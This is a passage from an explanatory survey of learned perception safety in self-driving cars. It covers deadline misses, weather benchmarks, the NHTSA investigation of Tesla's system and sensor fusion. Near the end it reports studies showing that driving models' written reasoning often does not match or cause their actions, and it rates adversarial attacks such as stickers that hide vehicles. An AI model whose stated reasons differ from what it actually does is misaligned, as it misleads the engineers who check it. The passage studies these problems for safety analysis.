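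Engineers used to design control software on the assumption that every computation meets its deadline. Zhu and colleagues consider this too pessimistic for modern systems and the usual alternative, in which any deadline may be missed, too weak for safety. They favour "weakly-hard" limits, which allow at most $m$ missed deadlines in any $K$ consecutive runs. The count can also include runs spoiled by a brief hardware error. *REPOSE* (2026), which uses such limits to make room for security checks, notes that control tasks can often miss a deadline with little effect on safety.

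How many missed deadlines are too many depends on the vehicle. In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues analysed a model of a tenth-scale racing car whose controller runs every 20 milliseconds and sends a zero command when it misses a deadline. They set 0.01 as the largest acceptable deviation from the ideal path. The deviation is at most 0.0070 if the controller never misses two deadlines in a row, but the bound rises to 0.0169 if it can miss two. The car is stable in both cases, so testing only for stability would not reveal that the second bound exceeds the limit. The bounds are conservative, so the true deviation with two consecutive misses may be smaller.

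The performance of complete driving networks can drop sharply as delay increases. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that, with added delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the tested networks completed 92–100% of their routes. At 200 milliseconds they completed at most 8% and collided on 83–100%. *SWIFT* (2026) reports results for a different system in the CARLA driving simulator, where the old steering and braking commands were held until new ones arrived. Its driving score was 50 at a delay of 500 milliseconds and 11 at one second, when it completed fewer than 1% of its routes successfully. The software and the routes differ, so neither figure is a general limit for cars. *Controller Design* gives a theoretical reason to expect some limit, because the highest frequency at which feedback works well,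 in radians per second, must be less than one divided by the delay in seconds. At 200 milliseconds that is 5 radians per second, or a little under one full cycle per second.

There is also a trade-off between accuracy and delay, because larger networks are usually more accurate but slower. Xu and colleagues simulated the small racing car braking to a halt with a small network on board, a large network on a remote server, or both. The small network had an error of 43% and took 0.02 seconds, while the large one had an error of 21% and took 0.2 seconds including transmission. Over 500 runs each, the average deviation from the ideal was 114 with the small network, 41 with the large one and 27 with a controller that combined them. In another set-up, the large network alone did better than the combination when its output took 0.02 seconds, but clearly worse when it took 0.04 seconds. Accuracy alone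 was therefore not enough to identify the better design. However, the simulation drew perception errors at random, so it did not cover errors that persist over time.

A network can detect an obstacle late even on a fast computer. *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears* (2026) points out that the moment of first detection depends on the network's accuracy, so detection delays and computation must fit within the same time limit. In the earlier emergency-braking example, the pedestrian is 20 m ahead and the car is travelling at 10 metres per second. Braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 7 m, which leaves 13 m, or 1.3 seconds, before the brakes must take effect. If the network misses the pedestrian for the first second, the rest of the system has 0.3 seconds.

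Bad conditions can cause both problems at once. *Belief-Space Perception Routing under Coupled Sensor Faults and Compute Contention* (2026) tests a policy that switches between perception settings when sensor faults and an overloaded processor tend to coincide. In fog, faults were rare (1.9%) but severe enough that the standard setting could not keep up when the processor was busiest. The policy cut missed deadlines in fog by 9.4 percentage points, but accuracy fell from 0.954 to 0.861. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how the car uses the less accurate outputs, which the number of missed deadlines doesn't measure. Xu and colleagues derive separate guarantees for late computations and for wrong estimates, and call the analysis of several simultaneous imperfections an open challenge.

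### When the loop repairs the damage

Networks make mistakes all the time, yet cars do not constantly leave their lanes, and the lane-keeping equation shows why. If the 3 m error lasts one step, a centred car moves 0.30 m, then drifts back to 0.27 m, 0.24 m and so on. If the error lasts two steps, the car reaches 0.57 m and is still in its lane. But if the car is already 0.4 m off centre and the wind is pushing it further out, one step takes it to 0.68 m and a second takes it over the line. So feedback corrects an error that ends before the car has used up its margin, and that margin depends on other recent errors and disturbances.

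Feedback also needs fresh information. In *Beyond Planning* (2026), a driving network held each command until the next perception result arrived, and its performance collapsed when results came only five times a second. When a fast control component kept adjusting the command between results, the driving score barely changed and the car's sideways offset grew only slowly. The fast component helps when perception results are late but not when they are wrong, since it works from the same results.

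Tracking software offers some protection against the network's errors. It predicts from earlier frames where a lane line or a pedestrian should be, and can discount an estimate that suddenly jumps by 3 m. It can also keep tracking a pedestrian for a few frames after the network stops detecting them. A gradual error is harder to reject because each new estimate is close to the last, and a false lane line that stays in view for several seconds may become the tracker's prediction.

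Some specifications explicitly allow brief errors. One in *RTAMT* (2025), a tool for checking such rules while a system runs, requires the perception error to fall back below 0.1 m within 5 seconds. This rule limits how long the error lasts but not how large it gets, so it needs a separate rule about the car's distance from other objects, which the same set of specifications includes. In the lane-keeping example, the 3 m error would move the car almost 2 m in 5 seconds.

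Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) express the engineer's objection mathematically in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*. They model missed detections as random switching between detecting and not detecting, add random measurement noise, and show that a class of such systems remains stable, using adaptive cruise control as the example. Stability is a weaker guarantee than staying within a safe distance, as the racing car showed. It also matters how the misses are modelled. In the simplest random switching, the chance of recovering in the next moment doesn't depend on how long the miss has lasted. But a network that misses a pedestrian because of what they are carrying may keep missing them for as long as they carry it.

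## How weather, light and sensor faults degrade learned perception

Fog, a low sun or dirt on a lens can impair a camera's view for minutes, so the perception errors they cause tend to last, and feedback does not correct lasting errors. Researchers measure these errors by running networks on recordings that were deliberately degraded or made in real bad weather. Testers also drive finished cars at dummies on a track, and regulators study crashes.

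### Building a corruption benchmark

A corruption benchmark starts with clean recordings and their correct labels. Many researchers use nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, recorded by cars with six cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The researchers damage the recordings by computer but keep the labels, because adding fog, for example, doesn't change which objects are in the scene. They usually train the network only on clean data and then test it on the damaged data.

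For fog, the damage follows a physical formula. *Foggy Cityscapes*, an early collection that *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes, applies the Koschmieder model to clear street images. If a point at distance $d$ has brightness $J$ in clear air, its brightness in fog is

$$I=J\,e^{-\beta d}+A\,(1-e^{-\beta d})$$

where $A$ is the brightness of the fog itself and $\beta$ is its density. At $\beta=0.02$ per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of about 150 m, an object 50 m away keeps 37% of its contrast and an object 100 m away keeps 14%. Raising $\beta$ gives the next severity level.

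Sensor faults are easier to imitate. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) uses eight corruptions at three severities, including opaque masks over the middle of the image and camera views set to zero to imitate failed transmission. To separate the effects, the test damages either all six camera images or the lidar data and leaves the other clean. In *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026) also consider weaker equipment, such as a lidar with one beam instead of 32, and damage both sensors at once.

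The usual score is average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are false, over all possible confidence thresholds. If $S_{\text{clean}}$ is the score on clean data and $\bar S_{\text{corrupt}}$ the average over all corruptions and severities, the relative loss is

$$R=\frac{S_{\text{clean}}-\bar S_{\text{corrupt}}}{S_{\text{clean}}}$$

This number can make a worse detector look better. A detector whose score falls from 40 to 38 has a smaller relative loss than one that falls from 75 to 68, though it is far worse in any weather. The average also gives a rare corruption as much weight as a common one, and it can hide a severe failure. If a detector loses 5% under nineteen corruption types and 76% under a twentieth, its average relative loss is only 8.55%.

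Average precision has a further drawback for safety work, because it covers all confidence thresholds and a car has to use one. Suppose a detector gives a pedestrian a confidence of 0.7 in clear air and 0.4 in fog, and the confidence of its false detections falls by as much. Its average precision hardly changes, but a car that ignores everything below 0.5 now misses the pedestrian. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* points out that most work on bad-weather detection reports average precision rather than results at the threshold a car would use. It studies whether a separate threshold for each kind of weather can recover the missed objects, although this also produces more false detections.

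### What recent detectors lose

In *MambaFusion* (2026), Narayanan, Sai and colleagues tested a camera-lidar fusion detector on nuScenes-C, a version of nuScenes with 20 types of corruption. Its score fell from 74.9 on clean data to 68.5, a relative loss of 8.55%. Snow was among the harder conditions because it degrades both sensors, so combining them helps less.

The detector proposed in *SB-BEVFusion* (2026), which fuses camera and lidar data, loses much more accuracy without lidar than without cameras. Its average precision was 0.674 with both sensors and 0.645 with lidar alone, about 4% lower. With cameras alone, the best detector in the comparison was another one, UniBEV, which reached only 0.35.

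This result does not show that cameras add almost nothing to a car. The detectors must place each object in three-dimensional space, which favours the sensor that measures distance directly, and they were trained with lidar available. A network trained from the start on cameras alone might do better than a fused network that has lost its lidar. The result does show that having two sensors is a weak safety argument until someone has switched off each one and measured how well the detector performs with the other.

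A damaged sensor can also undermine the data from a healthy one. Most current detectors convert camera and lidar data into two overhead maps of the scene and blend them early. Ding and colleagues explain that when one map is corrupted, blending lets the two interfere with each other, which can make the whole system perform worse. Their method separates information that should match across both sensors, such as an object's position and size, from information only one can supply, and gives more weight to whichever source seems reliable. They say the shared information survives better because corruption rarely destroys the same parts of it in both sensors. Fog, for example, blurs the camera image but weakens the lidar signal mainly at long distances.

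Heat and vibration can shift a camera relative to the lidar while both sensors still work. Narayanan and colleagues cite studies that found a drift of 0.5 to 2 degrees in vehicles in use. At 50 m, a drift of 2 degrees separates the camera's and lidar's positions for the same pedestrian by about 1.7 m sideways. The software may then treat one person as two, or discard one of the detections as a mistake.

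Nobody can rank these detectors by comparing results across papers. The field has moved from clean datasets such as KITTI to corrupted ones such as nuScenes-R and MultiCorrupt. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) notes that these datasets use different corruption methods, severity levels and scoring programs. It treats published results as context and bases its claims only on its own tests of detectors under the same conditions.

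### Simulated and real bad weather

The practical question about a corruption benchmark is whether networks that handle synthetic fog also handle real fog. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tested many networks on synthetic corruptions and on ACDC, a collection of driving images taken at night and in real fog, rain and snow, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores across the networks.

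| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Based on the squared correlations, scores in simulated snow account for about 75% of the variation between networks in real snow, while scores in simulated fog account for about 12% in real fog. The artificial snow looked quite unlike real snow to a human observer, so its predictive value does not depend on looking realistic. Averaged over all corruptions, the simulated scores correlated strongly with the real ones, and the paper concludes that they are a reliable stand-in for relative comparisons.

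A developer choosing between two networks can use the averaged benchmark to pick the sturdier one. But to support a claim that a car detects pedestrians in fog, the developer needs the detection rate in real fog, and a high correlation does not establish that rate. If every network did 30 points worse in real fog than in simulated fog, the correlation would still be 1.

The same gap appears when detectors are trained on simulated fog. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) trained detectors on artificial fog and tested them on real foggy scenes, where they did not convincingly outperform detectors trained only on clear weather. The study repeated the test with a second collection of artificial fog, in case its own method had caused the result, and again found no convincing advantage. It suggests that errors in the estimated distances may be one cause, which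 is plausible because, in the formula above, a wrong $d$ puts the wrong amount of fog on an object. According to the study, artificial fog could still be useful as a first stage of training before real data.

Real data are an alternative, but they are scarce. Foggy Driving, one of the real test sets that *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* lists, has 101 images. If a detector found 95 of 101 pedestrians, its true detection rate could easily be anywhere from about 88% to 98%, even if the images were a fair sample of fog. Simulators can produce any number of scenes. *FogDrive* (2026) simulates drives at three calibrated fog densities, but advises users to check any result on real measurements before relying on it in real fog. It also deliberately leaves the radar data undamaged, so it cannot show that radar works in fog.

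### Braking tests on a track

A track test measures whether the whole car stops, so the result depends on the threshold, the tracking software and the brakes as well as the network. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, published such a test in January 2025. Its engineers drove three 2023 models at 25 miles per hour towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road in the dark, and varied the dummy's clothing and the street lighting. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of the runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. The institute warned that reflective clothing, which makes people easier for drivers to see, may make them harder for some braking systems to detect.

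A standard list of disturbances such as fog, snow and blur would miss a reflective strip on a dark figure. The Forester relies on a pair of forward cameras, whereas the other two cars combine a camera with a radar. The number of sensor types did not decide the outcome, and a test of three models in one crossing scenario can't show what did.

In 2021, the American Automobile Association, a motoring club, tested four cars in simulated rain by spraying water onto their windscreens. The cars hit a stationary target vehicle in 17% of runs at 25 miles per hour and in 33% at 35 miles per hour. Because the water was sprayed onto the windscreen, the test mostly measured the effect on the camera's view. Real rain also fills the air ahead and lengthens the braking distance.

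### The investigation of Tesla's system in low visibility

On 17 October 2024 the US regulator NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's supervised driving system. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes after a Tesla entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with the system engaged. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury.

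The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002) on 18 March 2026, which TTNews reported could provide the basis for a recall. By then the case covered an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, including the same fatal crash. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) also lists six recent incidents that may be related and that the agency still had to analyse.

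When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced software meant to notice when the cameras' view is degraded. The defect NHTSA alleges is that this software fails to detect the degraded view and to warn the driver appropriately. The warning matters because the system relies on the driver as its fallback, and a driver who is warned in time can take over when a camera is blinded.

NHTSA's findings so far concern individual crashes. In those it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In its paper closing the preliminary stage, the agency says only that these cases "raise concerns" about the system in general. It has not determined that the vehicles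 have a defect, or that a radar would have prevented any of the crashes.

The nine crashes are also weak evidence of how often the system fails. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented a uniform search for such crashes, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. The agency's papers do not give the distance the cars drove in glare, fog or dust, which is needed to calculate a crash rate and compare it with that of human drivers.

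Tesla began work on a software update on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla's analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026 NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 requests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) concentrates on conditions that a car cannot clear for itself, and so mostly leaves out ordinary rain and darkness, for which there are wipers and headlights. Several of the requests ask for the measurements that a benchmark would report:

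- the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare
- the time from the first appearance of an obscured view to its detection, and from there to the alert
- how many examples of fog, glare and dust the training and test data for the degradation software contained
- any changes that Tesla made to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and what they cost in missed detections

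The agency also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. It listed 15 public statements and asked whether each implies more capability than the system has. One is a Tesla post claiming that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions".

The request that drew the most attention concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had handed it over earlier, and NHTSA considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents are not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that it almost certainly shows radar detecting what cameras miss, but this is an inference from the document's title.

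Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September. Those eight include the material on "Radar Saves Us" and the details of each crash. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, an article labelled as AI-generated in the Chinese motoring column 试驾备忘录, still treated the investigation as ongoing on 5 December 2026.

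### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Tesla removed the forward radar from new cars in 2021 and the ultrasonic parking sensors in 2022. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that the ambiguity created when sensors disagree is more dangerous than relying on one kind of sensor. In messages published by Electrek, he wrote that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise". He accepted that adding high-resolution radar would be better than using vision alone, but said that no such radar existed. Electrek's writer, a persistent critic of Tesla's decision, replies that such radars have been available for years and that Tesla's engineers reportedly warned Musk about rain or sun blinding the cameras.

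The arithmetic of combining measurements shows when Musk could be right. Let a camera and a radar each estimate the distance to the car ahead, with independent errors whose standard deviations are $\sigma_C$ and $\sigma_R$. The best combination weights each estimate by one over its variance, a rule that Narayanan and colleagues build into their detector, and the result has the variance

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{1/\sigma_C^2+1/\sigma_R^2}$$

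The combined variance is always smaller than either variance alone, so even an inaccurate second sensor helps if the software weights it according to its actual error. If the camera and radar each have an error of 1 m, the combined error is 0.71 m. If the radar error rises to 5 m, correct weights still give 0.98 m. But if the software keeps weighting both sensors equally, the combined error is 2.55 m, much worse than the camera alone.

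Musk's claim therefore depends on how well the software assesses each sensor's reliability. His worry is reasonable, because a network has to estimate the two variances itself, and its estimates may be wrong in weather that was rare in its training data. The interference that Ding and colleagues describe is the same problem inside a network. But it supports better fusion as much as fewer sensors, since dropping the radar also removes the only independent sign that the camera may be wrong.

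If a car with two obstacle sensors brakes whenever either reports an obstacle, it misses fewer obstacles but brakes for the false alarms of both. If it brakes only when both report one, it brakes for fewer false alarms but misses more obstacles. Two sensors can't settle a disagreement by majority, so the designer must decide in advance which error is worse. More false alarms are acceptable if the car only slows down and alerts the driver when the sensors disagree than if it brakes hard.

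The case for several kinds of sensor is that they fail under different conditions. Glare that saturates a camera does not affect a radar, which sends out its own radio waves, and a camera can help tell a bridge from a stopped lorry when the radar cannot. Many Chinese carmakers add lidar for this reason, according to 试驾备忘录. The nine crashes NHTSA identified happened in conditions where a second kind of sensor should help most. Whether radar would have helped in those cars depends on the radar and the software, and the agency has asked Tesla for its tests from before and after it switched to cameras only.

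Redundancy helps far less when failures share a cause. Suppose two sensors each miss 1% of obstacles. If the misses were independent, both would miss the same obstacle once in 10,000 cases. Now suppose heavy snow makes up 2% of driving, and each sensor misses 40% of obstacles in snow and 0.2% otherwise, which still averages to about 1%. Both then miss an obstacle in $0.02\times0.4^2\approx0.32\%$ of cases, about 32 times as often as if the misses were independent. Testing each sensor separately would not reveal this, because each would still miss about 1% of obstacles.

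Weather is only one reason sensors can fail together. A fault in a shared computer or power supply can disable every sensor, and a layer of slush can cover a camera and a lidar mounted side by side. Networks for different sensors may also learn from the same labels, so an object that the labellers left out is unlabelled in the training data for both. In the dusk scene, the large mirror adds a physical cause to the missing label because it deflects laser pulses as well as visible light. Where it hides the pedestrian's body, the lidar may also measure only empty road.

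## What it would mean to predict a neural network's behaviour

A network that misses a pedestrian in a foggy image will normally miss them again if given the same image. Most perception networks are deterministic, so the same weights and input give the same output. The exceptions are small. Some driving models draw random numbers while generating a path, and a processor that adds numbers in a different order can change the last digits of a result.

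A neural network's output is hard to know beforehand. The network has no readable rule like the two-second braking limit, so the only way to learn its output for an image is usually to run it on that image, and nobody yet has the images it will receive on future drives. In that sense the network is unpredictable, even though it does not behave randomly.

### Four questions about one detector

People who call a network unpredictable may be asking any of four questions. Suppose a car uses a detector that outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 that a pedestrian is ahead, and the car brakes when the confidence exceeds 0.5.

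| What one might predict | A possible answer | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs possible over a set of inputs | The confidence stays above 0.5 if no pixel of this image changes by more than 1% | The detector misses the same pedestrian a metre further left |
| Whether the output on the present image is wrong | This "empty road" is probably wrong | The warning comes too late to brake |
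| The average error rate over a domain | The detector misses pedestrians in 1% of daytime images | All the misses concern one person |
| What the vehicle does in the closed loop | The car stops in every simulated run of one crossing | The car fails at a different crossing |

A guarantee about a detector's output on a set of inputs can hold even when the detector is wrong. If the detector outputs "empty road" for the person behind the mirror, a proof that small pixel changes don't alter this output shows only that the detector will make the same mistake on the changed images.

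A detector's error rate does not determine what the car will do. Suppose testers film 100 pedestrians for 100 frames each, and the detector misses 100 of the 10,000 frames, an error rate of 1%. The car will probably stop for everyone if the detector misses one frame per pedestrian, but it may hit someone if all 100 missed frames show the same person. A regulator also cannot get the error rate from a run-time warning, because even with a flawless alarm, the regulator would not know before the sale how often it will go off.

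Even with good control software, a vehicle's behaviour depends on its perception. In simulations in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, the car finished all 54 scenarios safely when its controllers received the true state of the scene. With learned perception, it finished only 9 safely. In the other 45 it failed, for example by hitting the car in front or leaving its lane.

Each question has its own methods: mathematical proof for the possible outputs, run-time monitors for the present error, statistical testing for the error rate and system-level analysis for the vehicle. A proof that the detector outputs "pedestrian" for every image in its domain that contains one, and for no other image, would settle all three questions about the detector itself. But to state that theorem, someone must first define which images contain a pedestrian.

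### No formula for a pedestrian

A camera image is a grid of numbers, and no known formula picks out the pedestrians from those numbers. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) concluded in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that perception tasks such as recognising a pedestrian may be inherently impossible to specify. Rules only partly capture a category like "pedestrian", and people also need examples. A partial rule can still be useful. For instance, software could discard any "pedestrian" taller than nine feet, but a road sign of ordinary height would pass the same check.

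Defining a category in words doesn't solve the problem either. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from a dictionary definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot", and considers replacing the word with "person". That definition leaves out someone in a wheelchair. "Person" includes them, but also the driver of a parked car.

Developers therefore use labelled images in place of a written requirement. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) argues that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification, because a model can fit the set and still be wrong on other inputs. The white paper instead treats the dataset as part of the specification and requires it to be complete, correct and consistent, like any other requirement. This is reasonable, but completeness is hard to establish, because nobody can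 check that a dataset covers all pedestrians without knowing what all pedestrians look like.

Because of this gap, some of the ordinary tools of software assurance stop working. A reviewer of the braking rule can trace a hazard (the car hits someone) to a requirement (brake below two seconds), then to a line of code and a test of that line. For a network, the reviewer can trace the requirement no further than the weights. Code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests have run, also loses most of its meaning. A tester must try both branches of the braking rule to cover it, but a single image can run nearly every line of a network's program, because the program mostly repeats multiplications and additions.

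*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) cites an assessment by Salay and colleagues that about 40% of the software safety methods in ISO 26262 do not apply to learned models. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), seven of 19 interviewees brought up traceability, describing how hard it is to find the source of a missed performance target when a system mixes learned models with ordinary code.

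Another approach is to learn the missing definition. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied an Audi network that computes the next point for the car to steer towards. They wanted to prove that it never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. Since nobody can write "the road bends right" as a condition on pixels, they trained a second network to recognise bends from the first network's internal values.

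With this stand-in, Cheng and colleagues proved the property under certain assumptions. They could not prove the stronger property that the network never suggests driving straight on in a right-hand bend. For another condition, traffic in the neighbouring lane, the recogniser was hardly better than chance. They suspect that the steering network discards information not needed for steering, so the recogniser cannot detect that traffic from what remains. The proof also relies on a learned recogniser to define which images show a bend, so it may not cover images in which the recogniser misses one.

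### Rare cases and retraining

Without a definition, developers rely on the score on a test set. Suppose the set contains 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 20 use wheelchairs. A detector that misses all 20 and finds everyone else scores 99.8%. A team that checked wheelchair users separately would notice the failure, but 20 examples are too few to show that a detector is reliable. Even if it found all 20, its true miss rate could be as high as 14%, since a detector with that miss rate would still find all 20 about one time in 20. To lower that limit to 1%, the team would need to test about 300 wheelchair users with no misses. The team can't check a separate score for a group that nobody has thought to label.

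An average also treats errors as equal even when their consequences differ. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) gives the example that placing a truck too far away is more dangerous than placing it too near. It reports that gains on conventional benchmarks may not appear under criteria that account for such differences.

Retraining adds another problem, because a network with a better average can fail on cases that its predecessor got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these cases negative flips and measures their share of $N$ test examples as

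$$\text{NFR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i^{\text{old}}=y_i \ \text{and}\ \hat y_i^{\text{new}}\neq y_i\big]$$

where $y_i$ is the correct answer and $\hat y_i$ a model's answer. Suppose an update cuts the errors on 10,000 images from 500 to 300. It may have done so by repairing 350 old errors and adding 150 new ones, a negative flip rate of 1.5%. If those 150 images show children, the car has become more dangerous for children even though it makes fewer errors.

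Negative flips can occur even if the training data stay the same and only the network's design changes, as *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains. An updated model can also lose the old model's robustness to small input changes. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) found many negative flips in language models retrained on a larger dataset, so adding data does not prevent them. According to *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), no single signal reliably predicts which of a language model's answers will go wrong after an update. These language-model results do not give a rate of negative flips for pedestrian detectors, but they are a good reason to rerun the old tests after every retraining.

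Ordinary software updates also break things, but a reviewer can see which lines changed and concentrate on what depends on them. Retraining a network may change all its weights. Ullrich and colleagues note that fixed interfaces between modules help only if the new module meets its specification. A retrained network's specification was incomplete to begin with.

The interface can also be learned. In many end-to-end systems, perception passes the driving policy a list of numbers whose meaning emerged in training, and a retrained perception network may encode the same scene differently. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, inserted a small translation layer so that an unchanged driving policy could use the new numbers. In their hardest case, moving from real recordings to a simulator, the repaired system kept over 91% of its driving score, and the repair took 0.91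 hours compared with 22.18 for retraining. The drop in score still means that the car drives differently in some situations, which someone has to identify.

### Driving models that explain themselves

An end-to-end model is a single learned system that turns camera images into a planned path. If the path is its only output, an engineer has no intermediate output to test against a requirement such as "report every pedestrian within 30 m". *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists lack of interpretability as a main challenge of end-to-end systems, though they have fewer components than modular ones. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), most published work on end-to-end systems offers better test results rather than formal guarantees.

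Vision-language-action models seem to restore the missing output, because they write a short text, such as "slow down for the red traffic light ahead", before they produce a path. If the path were really based on this text, an engineer could check the text instead of a list of objects. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether the path is based on the text.

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained versions of a driving model with different information removed. The full version scored 92.4 out of 100 in simulated driving. A version with neither written reasoning nor camera images scored 92.5. A version that kept the reasoning and images but not the text about the car's speed, past movement and route scored 79.2. The models had evidently learned to continue the car's recent motion. The result partly reflects the test, since a car's speed and direction already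 reveal much about its next three seconds.

Other groups examined finished models, including Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from the chipmaker Nvidia. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) looked at scenes where a model's text described an upcoming move to the left or right. Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the described side in 71 of 155 scenes, about as often as expected by chance. The path of another model, AutoVLA, did so in 187 of 202 scenes from a different dataset.

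The Alpamayo figure probably exaggerates the mismatch between text and path, because a car that nudges left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it was pointing. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, warn about this effect of road curves and had people judge the paths in context. They first discarded 50 of 150 Alpamayo 1.5 texts as unreliable, mostly because they described something the images did not support. The path matched the text in 74 of the remaining 100 cases. Of the 26 mismatched paths, 7 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones.

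A text can also match the path without its meaning influencing the path. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared Alpamayo 1.5 with a model called ORION, whose texts agreed with its actions 74–100% of the time. One text made ORION plan a shorter path, and shuffling its words into nonsense did not change the effect. Repeating the word "depicts" had almost twice the effect. Alpamayo 1.5's texts agreed less with its actions, but their meaning did steer the car. When the researchers inserted a text about a car ahead on an empty road, the simulated vehicle travelled 20 m less in six seconds.

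Manalu and colleagues also found that Alpamayo 1.5 responds to the meaning of its text and that ORION largely does not. They still call the link weak because, unlike Nguyen and colleagues, they compared the text's effect with that of the camera images. Rewriting the decision in Alpamayo's text moved the path by at most 19% as much as blanking out the cameras did. Nguyen and colleagues used a simulator unlike the model's training data, which probably made the model rely less on the camera images, and they regard their effect sizes as upper bounds. The text therefore has some influence on Alpamayo's driving, but a safety engineer cannot treat it as the reason for what the car does.

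Defenders of end-to-end models reply that these models generalise better because no hand-written interface discards information. Ullrich and colleagues describe a street with free road ahead, a school on one side and a waiting school bus on the other. If a perception module passes on only that the road is free, the warning that children may run out is lost, whereas an end-to-end model can use the bus as a warning if it has learned to.

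Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, offer some support for the reply. They rewarded a model for reasoning that fits the scene, is coherent and leads to the chosen action. On artificially edited rare scenes, the model responded to the changes 1.6 times as well as a leading model. They also concede that a model could write perfectly consistent text but compute its path by a different process.

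Developers can also train an end-to-end model to produce intermediate outputs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) uses one such model, TransFuser++, which outputs obstacles and lane estimates along with its driving commands. Engineers can test those outputs, and *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* reports that making perception safer lowered the collision rate of end-to-end models. But a correct list of obstacles does not guarantee a safe path, because the model may compute its driving commands without using the list. The list is much more useful when a separate safety layer can use it to brake, as in *Synergistic Simplex*.

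### Rating five limitations

Specification, rare cases and opaque reasoning are different problems, and a developer has to decide which to tackle first. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (April 2026), Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner sort the weaknesses of camera perception networks into five groups. They assume a car at Level 3 or above with separate perception and planning modules.

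They examine each limitation twice. The safety analysis follows ISO 26262 and considers how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could still prevent the harm. The security analysis follows the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 and combines the impact of an attack with how feasible it is. Its ratings were:

| Limitation | Example of an attack | Security risk |
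|---|---|---|
| Generalisation: fails on unfamiliar inputs | Placing an object the network has never seen in front of the car | High |
| Robustness: fails on small or hostile changes | A sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road | High |
| Explainability: nobody can follow the decision | Causing errors that go unnoticed because nobody can trace them | Medium |
| Plausibility: accepts impossible scenes | Inserting an object that makes no sense in the scene | Medium |
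| Efficiency: needs too much computation | Flickering lights that slow perception down | Medium, or low for delayed output |

Delayed output can still cause harm despite its low rating. Pavlitska and colleagues consider it hard for an attacker to exploit, but their safety analysis assumes that no driver could intervene in time. For plausibility, they find that the safety impact is relatively low but that an attacker could take advantage.

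The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, and they acknowledge that they used neither accident data nor a panel of experts. Developers can use the method to check for limitations they have overlooked, but the ratings are not evidence of how often any limitation causes a crash.

### Are human drivers more predictable?

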